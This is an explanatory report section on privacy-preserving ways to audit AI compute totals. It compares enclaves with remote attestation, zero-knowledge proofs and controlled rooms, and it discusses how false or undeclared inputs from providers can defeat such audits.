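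### Confidential computing in place of an auditor

With confidential computing, a program does the auditor's task inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The three providers would use it as follows.

1. They agree on a short program that adds three numbers and outputs only "above" or "below," and each provider inspects the code.
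2. A cloud company loads the program into an enclave.
3. The hardware produces a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. This step is called remote attestation.
4. Each provider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.
5. Each provider encrypts its figure so that only this enclave can read it.
6. The enclave releases the answer with another signature.

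The providers have to trust the hardware's maker and the agreed program instead of trusting a human auditor with their figures.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves for a harder task, testing an AI model in a way that would keep its weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests.

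Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The overhead would matter little for a calculation as small as adding three numbers.

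Enclaves have a history of security failures. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that manipulate memory and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers enclaves unlikely to withstand every attack a government could mount. Running the same program on hardware from several makers would make a false answer easier to detect, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose all the figures.

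Measuring a whole training run inside protected hardware is much more ambitious. Ansari said in April 2026 that this kind of attestation still needed research. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining security features in the chips with separate devices that monitor network traffic and power use. They expect a determined government could probably get around these measures until there is substantial technical progress. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware could support checks between rival states. According to the UN board, the most optimistic estimate it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it can't be done.

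### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Suppose a developer wants to show a regulator that its cloud bills total less than 10^26 FLOP. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the bills without revealing them. It then expresses the calculation as a set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If the claim were false, the developer would almost certainly fail a challenge.

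This method relies on the mathematics behind the proof and on the equations correctly expressing the question, so the parties don't have to trust an auditor or a chip maker. It works best when one party has all the data. A, B and C would still need secure addition to combine their secrets, but each could attach a proof that its entry matched records it had already committed to.

A proof about a list of bills involves only additions and a comparison. Researchers have mostly worked on the much harder problem of proving that an AI computation took place as claimed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that prove single steps of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. Memory is also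 a limit. One test with a 13-billion-parameter model needed an 80-gigabyte GPU because it did not fit on a 40-gigabyte one.

If the thousandfold ratio also held for a 90-day training run, proving the run on the same hardware would take almost 250 years. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of a large language model's training, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove a property of the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

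Such a proof can't show whether a developer crossed a compute threshold, because it doesn't depend on how long the training took. But its order of steps would be useful in any compute audit. If a provider had to commit to its usage records before the auditor chose which servers and dates to check, the provider could not rewrite the records to suit the sample.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what a compute auditor needs. Its proofs cover the training steps and can disclose roughly how many training examples were used without revealing the examples themselves. However, it covers only fine-tuning, and it counts examples rather than FLOP.

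### Which method is ready to use?

| Method | What the parties must trust | Relevant example | Status for compute totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled room | The auditor and the room's security | Routine for official statistics | Similar audits proposed |
| Private matching | Providers follow the procedure, and the collector does not collude | Prototype built with a government body | Untested |
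| Secure addition | Enough parties keep their shares to themselves | Wage reports in Boston | Untested |
| Confidential computing | The hardware maker and the agreed program | Commercial hardware, with a prototype for testing AI models | Untested for totals; measuring whole training runs needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the equations | Prototypes for fine-tuning steps and model tests | Untested for billing records |

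"Untested" in the table means there appears to be no published trial with compute providers' records. For three providers and a few large customers, a controlled room is probably the best choice today, because it needs no new software and the auditor can ask questions. Secure addition would be more useful for regular checks of many customers, particularly if the providers can't agree on one auditor. If the result were "above," an authority could use its legal powers to obtain the underlying records.

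### What happens when the inputs are wrong?

All these methods can give a wrong answer even when the calculation is correct. Suppose that C's customer is a nominal intermediary whose papers name a false owner. Its identifier won't match the other two, so the calculation adds only 40 and 35 and gives a total of 75, which is below the threshold. The true total is 120, even though every share, signature and proof is valid.

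Leaving out C would have the same effect. C could also enter 15 instead of 45, which would reduce the total to 90. Counting the same chips twice through a reseller would raise the total.

These methods do not establish where the input data came from or whether a company has declared all its computing. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), an auditor who has accepted a zero-knowledge proof must still check the source of the approved input data before certifying compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a computing cluster, but excludes undeclared clusters from its scope. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared computing as separate from checking what a company has declared. To find hidden data centers, they suggest inspections, suppliers' records, satellite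 images and financial audits.

Privacy can make false inputs harder to find. An auditor in a controlled room might notice that A's customer and C's customer pay from the same bank account. In secure addition, nobody sees both records, so nobody would notice. The auditor should therefore trace who owns the customers and check whether any resellers are real businesses before the calculation starts.

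Afterwards, the auditor can open a sample of the committed entries, chosen partly by risk and partly at random, and compare them with power meter readings and bank statements. This gives up privacy only for the sampled entries.
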